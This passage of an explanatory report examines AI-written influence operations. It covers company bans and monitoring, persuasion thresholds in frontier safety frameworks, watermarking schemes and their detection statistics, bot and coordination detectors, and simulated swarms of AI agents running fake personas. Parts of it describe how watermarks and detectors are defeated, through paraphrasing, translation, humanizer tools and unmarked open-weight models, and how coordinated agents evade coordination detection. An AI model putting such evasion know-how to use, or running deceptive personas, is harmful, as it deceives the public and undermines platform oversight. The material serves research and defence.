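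Some operators don't switch to other models, however. Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs both used ChatGPT in 2026, when Chinese open-weight models were freely available and Chinese government teams were apparently using them. OpenAI said it couldn't tell why. One possible reason is convenience, since ChatGPT gave them English comments, cartoons and code in one place, with no servers to maintain. Others mix tools, such as a probably Russian user writing about African politics, who used ChatGPT to draft articles and to write image prompts for Google's Gemini.

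These few cases suggest that when AI companies limit text generation, well-funded operations with their own engineers move to other tools more completely than contractors do. CopyCop and the Chinese police units had state funding. A marketing firm with a monthly quota has more to lose from a ban, at least until it can buy an easy alternative.

### What a ban costs, and what investigators learn first

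A banned operator loses the account and the work stored in it. Opening another account requires a new email address and perhaps a new phone number or payment card, and may take a few days. OpenAI's reports of February and June 2026 don't give the number of banned users who came back.

A ban by an AI company does not remove the text that the operator has already posted, or the fake accounts that posted it. Rybar kept its 1.4 million Telegram subscribers after OpenAI banned the users who had supplied it with text. If another model can do the work, a ban mainly interrupts the operation.

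AI companies are arguably more useful as a source of intelligence. Operators give their chatbots plans, instructions from managers and reports to superiors, which social media platforms don't normally see. The ChatGPT account behind the Takaichi request led investigators well beyond that campaign. Its user mentioned a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published dissidents' personal details, and OpenAI matched the phrase to the logo of a site it had already connected to Spamouflage in 2024. An X account that used the Takaichi hashtag had earlier attacked Li Ying and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders, which linked the two campaigns.

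Other claims in the reports also matched events. The user described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for the dissident Jie Lijian, and in 2023 Voice of America reported a rumor of his death with the same features. The user claimed that operators had impersonated dissidents on Bluesky, and investigators found five accounts in Hui Bo's name, all created on December 5, 2024. A platform that saw only its own share of this activity would have had trouble recognizing that one organization was behind it.

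Platforms can also learn what to look for from operators' reports. The staff behind Data Center Bandwagon wrote that they should build trustworthy personas with everyday lives, and start their accounts with a mix of lifestyle, current-affairs and professional content. They also planned to keep backup accounts and separate the activity of different accounts so that Facebook wouldn't notice the coordination. Companies share leads with each other, as Meta and OpenAI did about the Africa operation and the Burke Institute. OpenAI also passes information to governments. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reported that the company did so for a Russian operation in Latin America whose users had mainly asked ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. Refusals would have withheld little published text from that operation, but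 it was still exposed through those reports.

The Takaichi case also shows a tradeoff between banning a user and learning about their operation. ChatGPT declined to help with the plan, but the account stayed open, and two weeks later the user came back with the hashtag that let investigators find the campaign. If OpenAI had banned the account immediately, it would have lost that lead without stopping the operation. But a user whose account stays open can keep getting help with everything the model doesn't refuse.

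This source of intelligence has limits. Operators may exaggerate their successes to their bosses, and OpenAI could neither prove nor disprove much of what the Chinese user claimed. Other operators can learn from published reports to keep their paperwork out of ChatGPT. If refusals drive operators to open-weight models, investigators lose this evidence. The monitoring also covers innocent customers, and its value depends on how carefully a company treats what it reads.

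### Company thresholds for persuasion

AI companies also test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and add safeguards or hold a model back if it crosses a set threshold. OpenAI used to track persuasion this way, alongside abilities such as helping to make biological weapons, but dropped persuasion from the list in April 2025.

OpenAI's framework covers severe harms, meaning those on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A risk must also be new compared with what older tools allowed, and its harm must be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't meet these criteria. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behavior, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

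Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that the omission might mean OpenAI now treats persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or is folding it into its existing rules. OpenAI's decision has some support, since none of the influence operations in its reports came near that scale of harm. But a test that requires immediate or irreparable damage will tend to exclude harms that build up slowly, such as declining trust in elections, however large they become.

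Google moved the other way in September 2025, when its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably lead to severe harm on a large scale. A representative told Axios that the laboratory had built new tests, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). According to Google DeepMind (2026), researchers in these tests measure people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, a model without such instructions, or a comparison without AI. Afterward they measure attitudes again and look for changes in behavior.

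Google's threshold for manipulation is still in place, but its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, labels the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. The update also added a lower warning level, which triggers lighter safeguards, for biological and similar weapons but not for manipulation.

In 2026 OpenAI returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and names influence operations and election interference as examples. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks before release, but it has not yet settled how to do so for manipulation and has set no capability tiers for it. It argues that monitoring after release works better against influence operations than testing before release.

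The persuasion experiments support that argument. Models differ much less in persuasiveness than posts differ in reach, so a test score would do little to predict what an operation could achieve with a model. Google's threshold also concerns changes in people's beliefs while they interact with the model, but someone who reads a fake comment on X never interacts with the model that wrote it. The threshold better fits chatbots that argue with people directly.

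Both companies therefore depend on monitoring against the influence operations they have seen so far, and outsiders can't count the operations that monitoring misses. Google's rules also allow for displacement. When deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, Google may consider whether a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. It acknowledges that some of its precautions benefit society much less unless other developers adopt them too.

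## Can AI-written text be recognised after it leaves the model?

An AI company can monitor a comment only until the user copies it out of the chat window. A photo file can carry a record of its origin, but a comment pasted into X is only text. To tell whether a model wrote it, the platform needs either a trace the model left in its choice of words or a detector that infers machine authorship from the style.

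### Counting green words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a simple way to mark AI-written text so that it can be recognised later. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary for how well it would fit next, then picks one partly at random. Before the pick, the watermarking software uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. The model then picks green tokens more often than chance would predict. The lists change at every step, so readers don't notice any favoured words. Where only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the small increase makes almost no difference.

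A detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and calculates how far the count is from chance:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share expected to be green by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text exceeds about three times in 100,000.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step (γ = 0.5) and the marked text is 65 percent green. A 30-token comment has 19.5 green tokens on average instead of the 15 expected by chance, so z is 4.5 / 2.74, or about 1.6. Roughly one in twenty unmarked comments would score that high. An 800-token article has 520 green tokens instead of 400, so z is 120 / 14.1, or about 8.5, which unmarked text would practically never reach. Because z grows with the square root of the length, a text needs about 178 tokens, or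 roughly 130 words, to reach a z of 4.

A stronger mark would work on shorter text. In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests, 200-token passages averaged about 80 percent green tokens, and the detector identified 98.4 percent of the passages. At 80 percent green, 45 tokens would be enough to detect the mark.

Google's version, SynthID-Text, replaces the bonus with a tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The model draws several candidate tokens in its usual way, say eight, and a secret function scores each one 0 or 1. The software pairs the candidates, keeps the higher scorer from each pair and repeats this with a new function until one token remains. The detector averages the scores of the tokens in the text. Google compared about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the mark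 and found no significant difference in users' ratings, so it adopted the mark for Gemini.

SynthID-Text also needs enough text, and it needs a model with more than one plausible choice for the next word. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more predictable in their word choices, and that training on human feedback can make them more predictable still. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested older, less predictable models, so their 80 percent figure may be too high for a current chatbot.

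### Adding up short comments

Operators such as those behind STORM-2035 generate their comments in batches. If one account posts several watermarked comments, a platform can combine them and test them as one text.

| Text tested | Tokens | z at 65 percent green | z at 80 percent green |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comment | 30 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Six comments | 180 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Twelve comments | 360 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
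| One article | 800 | 8.5 | 17.0 |

On these figures six comments are enough, but real accounts would need more. SynthID-Text's scores depend on the four preceding tokens, so a detector that has only the comment can't score its first four tokens, which are 13 percent of a 30-token comment. Mixing in human writing raises the number of comments needed much more. If a person writes half of the account's comments, the green share falls to 57.5 percent and the platform needs about 24 comments to reach a score of 4.

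Repeated slogans can make human text look machine-written. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' watermarking scheme always gives the same pair of words the same color. If a hashtag happens to be green, the color the watermark favors, a thousand real supporters who repeat it could be mistaken for a machine when a platform pools their posts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair only once, but this leaves less text to test in the most repetitive campaigns.

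Pooling the comments from a network of accounts and checking them for a watermark could reveal operators who post only one or two from each account. But the platform first has to know which accounts belong together, and by then it already has other evidence against them. The watermark would mainly confirm the platform's suspicion and identify the company whose model wrote the text.

AI companies have a cruder method that works better on single comments. They can keep a record of everything a model writes and search it for matches, as Dathathri and colleagues describe. A whole sentence is usually distinctive enough to identify a match. OpenAI's investigators worked in the opposite direction, tracing the Fish Food comments from ChatGPT to social media. The method fails if the operator changes the wording, and it requires the company to store its customers' conversations.

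### Detectors that need no watermark

Other detectors look for statistical patterns typical of AI writing. Some measure how predictable each word is to a language model, and others are classifiers trained on human and AI text. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) tested three freely available detectors of the first kind on news, reviews and Wikipedia text. With the threshold at each length set to wrongly flag 5 percent of human passages, the best detector caught 10.5 percent of 10-token AI passages and 59 percent of 200-token ones.

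Using a single threshold for all text lengths causes more false positives on short passages. A score averaged over ten tokens varies much more than one averaged over 200, so more human passages cross the threshold by chance. When Janga and Zhan set the best detector's threshold on 200-token passages and applied it to 10-token ones, the detector wrongly flagged 29 percent of the human text.

Commercial detectors do better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested them on human passages written before 2020 and on versions of those passages generated by four AI models. On passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5 percent of human text in any genre, and GPTZero at most 3.3 percent. Pangram missed few AI passages apart from some news items, while GPTZero missed many more. These results come from small samples of reviews, blogs and news, and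 Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold to suit their own data. Political replies on social media may be harder to classify.

The research organization Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words, using the versions available in June 2026. The detectors caught almost all AI text written from a simple prompt. When a model read five passages by a particular author and imitated them, the detectors missed 10 to 18 percent of the imitations.

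Accuracy also varies by language. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested a classifier on Kazakh, which has far less training text than English. At its default threshold, the classifier wrongly flagged 26.9 percent of 50-word excerpts of human writing as AI-generated. A threshold fitted to that length cut the rate to 1.5 percent, and the classifier still caught 79 percent of the AI excerpts.

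| Text | Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text caught | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | Best open detector | 5 percent, by design | 10.5 percent | Janga and Zhan |
| 50 tokens | Best open detector | 5 percent, by design | 21.6 percent | Janga and Zhan |
| 200 tokens | Best open detector | 5 percent, by design | 59 percent | Janga and Zhan |
| Under 50 words | Pangram | 0 to 2.5 percent | Most, with gaps in news | Jabarian and Imas |
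| 50 words, Kazakh | Classifier with a threshold for that length | 1.5 percent | 79 percent | *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* |
| About 500 words | Three commercial detectors | 0 to 4 percent | 99 to 100 percent, or 82 to 90 percent for imitations | Epoch AI |

As with AI companies' own classifiers, even a low error rate would lead to many false accusations. At 2.5 percent, there would be 25,000 a day for every million human comments posted daily. Substack, a newsletter platform, avoids the problem. According to Net Influencer's *Substack Launches AI-Detection Tools With Pangram to Flag AI Generated Content*, readers can scan posts, replies and comments, but only those longer than 100 words. Most of the comments in OpenAI's takedown reports would be too short to scan.

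Pooling posts from the same account helps these detectors too. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users, trained classifiers on the results, and tested the classifiers on real Twitter bots. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. One of their best classifiers had an AUC of 0.72 on single posts and about 0.97 when it averaged 20 posts per account. But these bots were several years old and had revealed themselves in their posts, so today's would probably be harder to catch.

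If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of comments at random, a platform that suspends every account with one flagged comment will suspend about 40 percent of the people who have written 50. Averaging each account's scores avoids this, but it removes only random errors. If a detector misclassifies someone's usual style as machine-written, scoring more of that person's posts reinforces the error. *Style as a Confound* (2026) examined 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, each before and after professional editing. Across 13 detectors, the share of human-written texts wrongly flagged ranged from zero to 100 percent. Immigrants and other people who comment in a second language could face the same problem on a platform that relies on a poor detector. A watermark is fairer in this respect because its test depends on a secret list, not on how polished the writing is.

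### Rewriting, translation and unmarked models

Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that an editor would have to change roughly a quarter of the tokens in a long text to remove a strong watermark. That is tedious by hand, but a second model can reword the whole text in seconds. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of paraphrasing weakens SynthID-Text. Translating watermarked text should also remove the mark, since the detector looks for particular tokens. But an operator who drafts in Persian and uses a watermarking model to translate into English will get marked English.

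The software that picks each token also adds the watermark. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers control that software, so operators like CopyCop's could leave the watermark out.

Detectors that don't rely on a watermark can sometimes still identify text from such models, but their accuracy varies. The classifier in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* caught 99.8 percent of text from the kinds of model it had trained on, but only 48 and 69 percent from two models built for Kazakh. Operators can also buy "humanizers", programs that rewrite AI text to sound human. After one of these rewrote the passages in Jabarian and Imas's test, GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught most of them.

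Watermarks could also be forged. If attackers learn enough about the key to put Gemini's mark on text that Gemini didn't write, the mark loses its value as evidence.

### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. The duty began on August 2, 2026 for new systems. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market until December 2, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the EU is still writing the common technical standards, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026).

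The EU AI Act requires marks on AI-generated text to be reliable only as far as is technically feasible, so providers could argue that a two-sentence comment is too short to carry one. Tools that only help with editing and don't substantially change the user's text are exempt. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic set out how it would mark Claude's text when the rules took effect.

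Article 50 doesn't require platforms to look for the marks. It requires organizations that publish AI-written text on matters of public interest to disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. A covert operator would ignore that rule or falsely claim the exemption.

China's labeling rules, in force since September 1, 2025, require AI services to put a visible label on generated text and other media and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check files for the hidden label and mark content as suspected AI if they find other signs that AI generated it. But a user who copies a paragraph out of a file leaves the metadata behind and can delete the visible label. A service may also supply text without the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for adding one. The service must then keep a log for at least six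 months, which could help an investigator more than the label would.

California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for detecting them. Lawmakers postponed its start date from January 2026 to August 2, 2026. The act doesn't cover text, so it would apply to an operation's video of an AI-generated newsreader but not to AI-written comments below it.

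### What a label does to readers

A platform that recognizes AI text can label it. Gallegos and colleagues tested such labels and found that they left messages about as persuasive as before. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate readers judged the messages to be or on whether they intended to share them. Nearly all the participants believed the labels, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. But the label attributed the message to an expert AI model, which may have sounded like a recommendation.

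A label could matter more on a fake comment than on an essay. An essay's arguments are the same whoever wrote them, but a comment from a nurse who lives near the proposed base persuades largely because readers believe she is real. Gallegos and colleagues didn't test messages from invented people. A label still wouldn't prove that the nurse was invented, because a real nurse might use a chatbot to tidy her English. Professional writers use AI too, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025).

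Labeling AI-written text could also help operators whose text goes unlabeled. If readers come to expect labels on machine-written comments, they may assume that unlabeled ones were written by people. A contractor using a model that doesn't mark its output would then gain credibility because honest users follow the labeling rule.

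## Can platforms still find fake accounts when language models run them?

If a contractor runs fake accounts posing as a nurse and a farmer, the platform has records of when each account signed up, who follows it, when it posts, and whether the two tend to appear in the same places. It has these records whether a person or a language model wrote the posts. Detection software searches them for social bots, which are accounts run wholly or partly by software, and for groups of accounts that work together. Language models mainly change what the accounts write, so how much they help an operator hide depends on how heavily detectors rely on wording.

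### Accounts, posts and groups

Some detectors score one account at a time. Researchers train a classifier on measurable features of accounts that people have labeled as bots or humans. Botometer, a tool from Indiana University, scored Twitter accounts from 0 to 5 using more than 1,000 features of their profiles, posts and social networks. Critics say such tools mostly recognize the kinds of bots they were trained on. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne et al., 2026) points out that operators adjust their tactics to look normal, so the features that once gave them away weaken or disappear.

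Other detectors analyze only the posts. They may count links and hashtags, as spam filters do, or look for signs of machine writing. Machine-writing detectors work poorly on single comments and better on an account's posts combined.

Coordination detectors look for accounts that behave too much alike. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains that this approach assumes legitimate users are to some degree unique in what they do online. An analyst lists each account's actions, such as the links it shared, and connects accounts whose lists overlap. If two accounts each shared 20 links and 15 were the same, their similarity is 15/20, or 0.75. Two strangers with one link in common would score 0.05. Analysts built the British election data used by Di Marco and colleagues this way. They started with the most influential accounts, compared every pair, kept only the top 1 percent of similarity scores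 and looked for clusters. Accounts in a cluster acted together but aren't necessarily fake, since a party's volunteers may also share the same links.

If a language model words every post differently, detectors that score accounts lose only their text-based features. Filters that look for templates lose most of the evidence they relied on. Coordination detectors can no longer match repeated sentences, but they can still compare links, timing, followers and the meaning of posts.

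### Why an accurate detector still flags mostly real people

Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts and 2 percent of them are fake. Its detector catches 90 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 3 percent of real accounts. It catches 18,000 of the 20,000 fakes but flags 29,400 of the 980,000 real accounts. Of the 47,400 accounts it flags, only 38 percent are fake. If only 0.2 percent of the platform's accounts were fake, about 6 percent of the accounts flagged by the same detector would be fake.

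For nine out of ten flagged accounts to be fake, the platform would have to cut its false alarms from 3 percent of real accounts to about 0.2 percent. It could also run a second check on the flagged accounts. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it would leave 16,200 fake accounts and 882 real ones, so 95 percent would be fake. But the mistakes are usually related. For example, a new user with few followers who writes in a second language may look suspicious to both checks.

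### The fox8 botnet

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it declined a request, and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. Most of the accounts they checked by hand belonged to people sharing something ChatGPT had written. Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news. By following those links, Yang and Menczer found 1,140 accounts that appeared to belong to one network. The network mainly promoted cryptocurrency, so it was closer to spam than to an influence operation.

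About 81 percent of the fox8 network's 1,205 self-revealing tweets were refusals to write something harmful. The AI model's refusals helped expose the network because its operator posted them without reading them. An operator who filtered out such phrases would not have appeared in the search. Yang and Menczer suspected that fox8 was a small part of a larger problem, but their method couldn't measure what it missed.

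Botometer caught almost none of the bots. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed, and the bots looked ordinary individually. Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, and they posted a balanced mix of original tweets, replies and retweets. They stood out as a group because each bot had about 14 of the others as followers, with little variation, whereas real networks have a few popular accounts and many with hardly any followers. Any two bots were also about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as any two people in a comparison group who had tweeted about AI.

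Yang and Menczer then tried to find such bots from their text alone. They averaged the scores that OpenAI's text classifier of the time gave to each account's tweets, and chose the threshold that worked best on a dataset with equal numbers of bots and people. On 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, that threshold flagged 815, or 41 percent. Only a few of the 250 highest-scoring accounts looked suspicious when the researchers inspected them. Many had posted only one or two very short tweets, and the classifier gave high scores to "thank you" and "amen". Commercial text detectors have improved greatly since then, but a threshold set on a dataset that is half bots will still flag too many people on a platform where bots are rare.

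### Newer detectors and their test data

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 existing detectors on the fox8 accounts and on BotSim-24, a set of simulated accounts run by language models. Several detectors that were more than 80 percent accurate on fox8 fell to between 48 and 66 percent on BotSim-24, where guessing would be right half the time. One detector that learns from the connections between accounts still got 97 percent right. The paper's own system, which combines profile text, activity patterns and AI-text scores, reached 98.5 percent on fox8 and 97.5 percent on BotSim-24.

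On fox8, that system caught 98.7 percent of the bots and wrongly flagged about 1.8 percent of the real accounts. On the platform with 2 percent fakes, it would flag roughly 19,700 fake accounts and 17,200 real ones. Only about half of the flagged accounts would be fake, even though the system was among the most accurate detectors published for these bots.

The profile data alone did as well as the whole system on both datasets, so the posts added little. That would help platforms if it held outside the test data, but it may not. The human accounts in the fox8 dataset came from collections made years before the bots were found, so a classifier may partly learn to tell old data from new. The simulated profiles in BotSim-24 may also reflect the habits of the people who designed them.

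Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, tested the effect of rewording more directly. He took 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43 percent of them bots, and trained one classifier on account features such as age and follower counts, which had an AUC of 0.977, and another on text, which had an AUC of 0.830. When he rewrote the bots' tweets to use links, hashtags and capital letters as people do, the text classifier's AUC on a held-out test fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the account classifier's barely changed.

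The account classifier's results were stable partly because changing a tweet can't change the age of the account that posted it. The rewriting followed fixed rules and didn't involve a language model, and the accounts date from 2018 or earlier. The comparison also favors the account classifier because 46 percent of the humans in the dataset had verified badges, against 1 percent of the bots, and celebrities are easier to tell from bots than ordinary users are. The bots were on average 2.7 years younger than the humans, but most fox8 accounts were older than seven years, so account age wouldn't have caught them. Katyal acknowledges that operators who patiently build up accounts, or use stolen ones, would defeat much of his method.

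Ariyarathne and colleagues look for changes in an account's habits instead. They turn its history into a string of symbols for posting, resharing, replying and pausing, cut the string into short pieces, and measure how much each piece differs from the ones before it. Human accounts tend to change moderately. Some bots hardly change, while others change abruptly, perhaps because someone has repurposed them. In data on state-backed campaigns, accounts from the same campaign changed in similar ways, which could link them even if their posts shared no words. In some campaigns, including one in Venezuela, accounts differed only slightly from ordinary users, and Ariyarathne and colleagues note that detection is hardest when people run the accounts.

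Language models can also help detect fake accounts, but asking a chatbot whether an account is a bot works poorly. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta et al., 2026), a small Llama model was right 51 percent of the time on an older Twitter benchmark, and 46 percent after seeing four examples. A detector trained for the task beat the language models on all three benchmarks. Language models help more as part of a larger system. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) reports gains of up to 9 percentage points, on a measure that combines missed bots with false alarms, for detectors that add a language model's analysis of the text to images, timing and networks.

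### Finding a campaign whose posts are all different

Platforms rarely know for certain which accounts belong to a campaign, so researchers can't easily count what a detector misses. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem by adding their own campaigns to real data. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025. An open-weight model wrote posts for 5, 10 or 20 invented channels, which promoted a fictional story among ordinary posts on the day's news. The researchers published none of these posts on Telegram and ran five coordination detectors on the combined data.

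| What the detector compares | Easier campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | All channels post the same text | 1.00 | Each channel words it differently | 0.36 to 0.53 |
| Shared links | Posts carry the same link | 1.00 | Posts carry no link | About 0.5 |
| Timing | Channels post together | 0.95 to 0.97 | Channels post at different times | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Similar words | Reworded posts about a named organization | 0.86 to 0.93 | Reworded posts with vague claims | 0.74 to 0.80 |
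| Similar meaning | Frequent campaign posts | 1.00 | Infrequent posts with vague claims | 0.87 to 0.94 |

Detectors based on identical text, shared links or timing each worked only on campaigns that left that trace. Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better. Software turns each post into a list of numbers so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists, even in different languages. This method found every campaign that posted often, including those written half in Russian and half in English.

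The detector's score for the infrequent campaigns was nearly as high, at 0.94, but that score measures how it ranks a random pair of channels, and an analyst has to start at the top of the list. Of the ten channels ranked most suspicious, only one on average belonged to the campaign, and in the hardest version usually none did. To catch eight of the ten campaign channels in that version, the detector had to flag about 32 real channels, or 16.6 percent of them.

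Those errors fell unevenly across political groups. The detector wrongly flagged 30 percent of channels devoted to alternative views of geopolitics and 27 percent of those aligned with Iran, but only 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of the groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain. The wrongly flagged channels tended to relay the same news agencies, which makes independent channels look coordinated. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) reports a similar problem with the Reddit forum r/CredibleDefense, whose members scored as unusually alike because they all use specialist military vocabulary.

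Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which AI agents played 100 of the real channels. All five detectors failed there because posts by the simulated ordinary channels were already about 40 times more alike in meaning than posts by the real channels. The agents all used one model and read the same news, so posts by real users who write with various chatbots would be much less alike. But if more people let a model phrase their posts, a campaign would stand out less. Persuasion also seemed to make detection harder in the simulation. Some ordinary channels that had seen the campaign repeated its story in their own words, and the meaning detector then flagged many of them as members of the campaign.

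### Did operations change between 2016 and 2024?

Rewording can defeat repeated-text detection in a test, but it is harder to show that real operations have switched to it. *Amplification to Synthesis* (Cho and Yoon, 2026) compares tweets from the evenings of presidential debates in 2016 and 2024. Retweets fell from 40 percent of posts to 0.01 percent. Average word overlap between posts on the same topic, measured as the share of two posts' combined vocabulary that appears in both, fell from 0.99 to 0.27. Cho and Yoon interpret these changes as a shift from repeating messages to generating new ones, consistent with the use of AI.

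The two sets of tweets come from different populations, however. The 2016 set contains 1,063 posts by accounts that Twitter had tied to the Russian troll farm. The 2024 set contains 132,923 posts from a general collection of tweets about the election, and nobody has shown that any of them came from an influence operation. Comparing the two sets would probably show large differences even if influence operations had not changed.

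The retweet figure may mostly reflect how the 2024 posts were collected. At 0.01 percent, only about 13 of the 132,923 posts were retweets, implausibly few for an evening when people were reacting to a debate. The collection probably left most retweets out. Cho and Yoon acknowledge that the teams behind the two datasets may have gathered and filtered posts differently. The overlap figure isn't independent evidence, since the near-identical posts of 2016 were largely retweets. Cho and Yoon's 2024 examples of varied wording on one theme are about Taylor Swift endorsing Kamala Harris, and they read like news outlets reporting the same event.

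Cho and Yoon's timing comparison has a similar weakness. In 2016, 91 percent of the trolls' posts went out in the same second as another troll post, which is strong evidence of automation. To match the size of that set, Cho and Yoon drew 1,063 posts at random from 2024, and only 8.3 percent shared a second with another post in the sample. But a sample of fewer than one post in a hundred will rarely include two from the same second, even if a network posted in unison.

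Cho and Yoon describe the study as exploratory and say it does not confirm that AI caused the differences. A fair test would compare known operations from both periods, collected in the same way, with ordinary users from each period as a control. Wack and colleagues came closer with DC Weekly by comparing the same site before and after it began using GPT-3.

### Swarms of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that can take actions, such as posting or following, as well as write. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, a 2026 *Science* paper by Daniel Thilo Schroeder and 21 co-authors, defines a malicious swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, adjust to reactions as they happen, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. One operator could run thousands of personas. The agents could join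 a community, learn its slang and stay for months. They could also try many versions of a message and spread the ones that do best.

Schroeder and his co-authors expect swarms to weaken coordination detection because the accounts would no longer post the same thing at the same time. They want platforms to monitor continuously for unusual coordination, with public audits, and to offer users an optional "AI shield" that marks or hides posts likely to come from a swarm. They expect these measures to make swarms more costly to run and easier to discover, but not to stop all of them. They also warn that people will falsely accuse each other of being bots to discredit them. Given the base rates, detectors would probably add many false accusations of their own.

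The paper is mainly a forecast, and it describes the harms as conditional. It notes that the Russian troll farm's tweets had no detectable effect in 2016 and points to the limits of human operators, which AI could remove. This argument is weaker than it looks, because most of those tweets reached a small group of users, many of whom probably agreed with them already. More posts and faster replies wouldn't by themselves reach a different audience. AI agents would have to win followers among people who disagree or are undecided, and nobody has yet measured how well they do that on a real platform.

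Simulations show that AI agents can coordinate without an elaborate command structure or a human directing each step. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a small social network in which 10 campaign agents had to promote a candidate and a hashtag among 40 ordinary agents. Campaign agents who knew only the goal directed 82 percent of their reshares to teammates' posts. The figure was 96 percent when they also knew who their teammates were, and 94 percent when they held regular discussions and voted on strategy.

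The campaign agents were also easy to tell apart from the ordinary agents. Their posts had an average similarity in meaning of about 0.9 (1 means identical), against 0.62 for ordinary agents' posts, and their choices of what to reshare overlapped about three times as much. Coordination brought them more reshares from ordinary agents, 1.19 per post against 0.75, but no more comments and no more diverse an audience. Campaign agents made up a fifth of this tiny network, nobody was removing their accounts, and they weren't instructed to hide. The study is therefore better evidence that agents can organize themselves than that they can do so without being detected.

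*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the *Science* paper, reports much larger simulations. It compared runs of 10,000 simulated civilians with and without 1,000 campaign agents. On a scale from 0 to 10, the campaign increased trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points each and reduced trust in public institutions by 0.34 points. Those are small shifts for one campaign agent per ten civilians, although only about half the civilians had interacted with one.

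When a simulated civilian saw a relevant post, a language model rated how persuasive it was, and a formula multiplied the rating by factors such as the civilian's trust in the source to calculate the change in the civilian's opinion score. The researchers had therefore built in the assumption that persuasive posts move opinions, and they state that the results don't estimate real-world persuasion. The system is useful because it records each step from the campaign's plan to a civilian's changed score, so others can vary an assumption and see the effect.

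### The GoLaxy documents

The leading evidence that a company has tried to build something like this is a set of leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese firm. Researchers at Vanderbilt University described the documents in 2025, and the research group Doublethink Lab has also reviewed them. According to *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026), they describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of pieces of data a day, builds psychological profiles of political targets and generates content for them. The paper also reports that the review documented campaigns against Hong Kong's protest movement in 2020 and around Taiwan's 2024 election.

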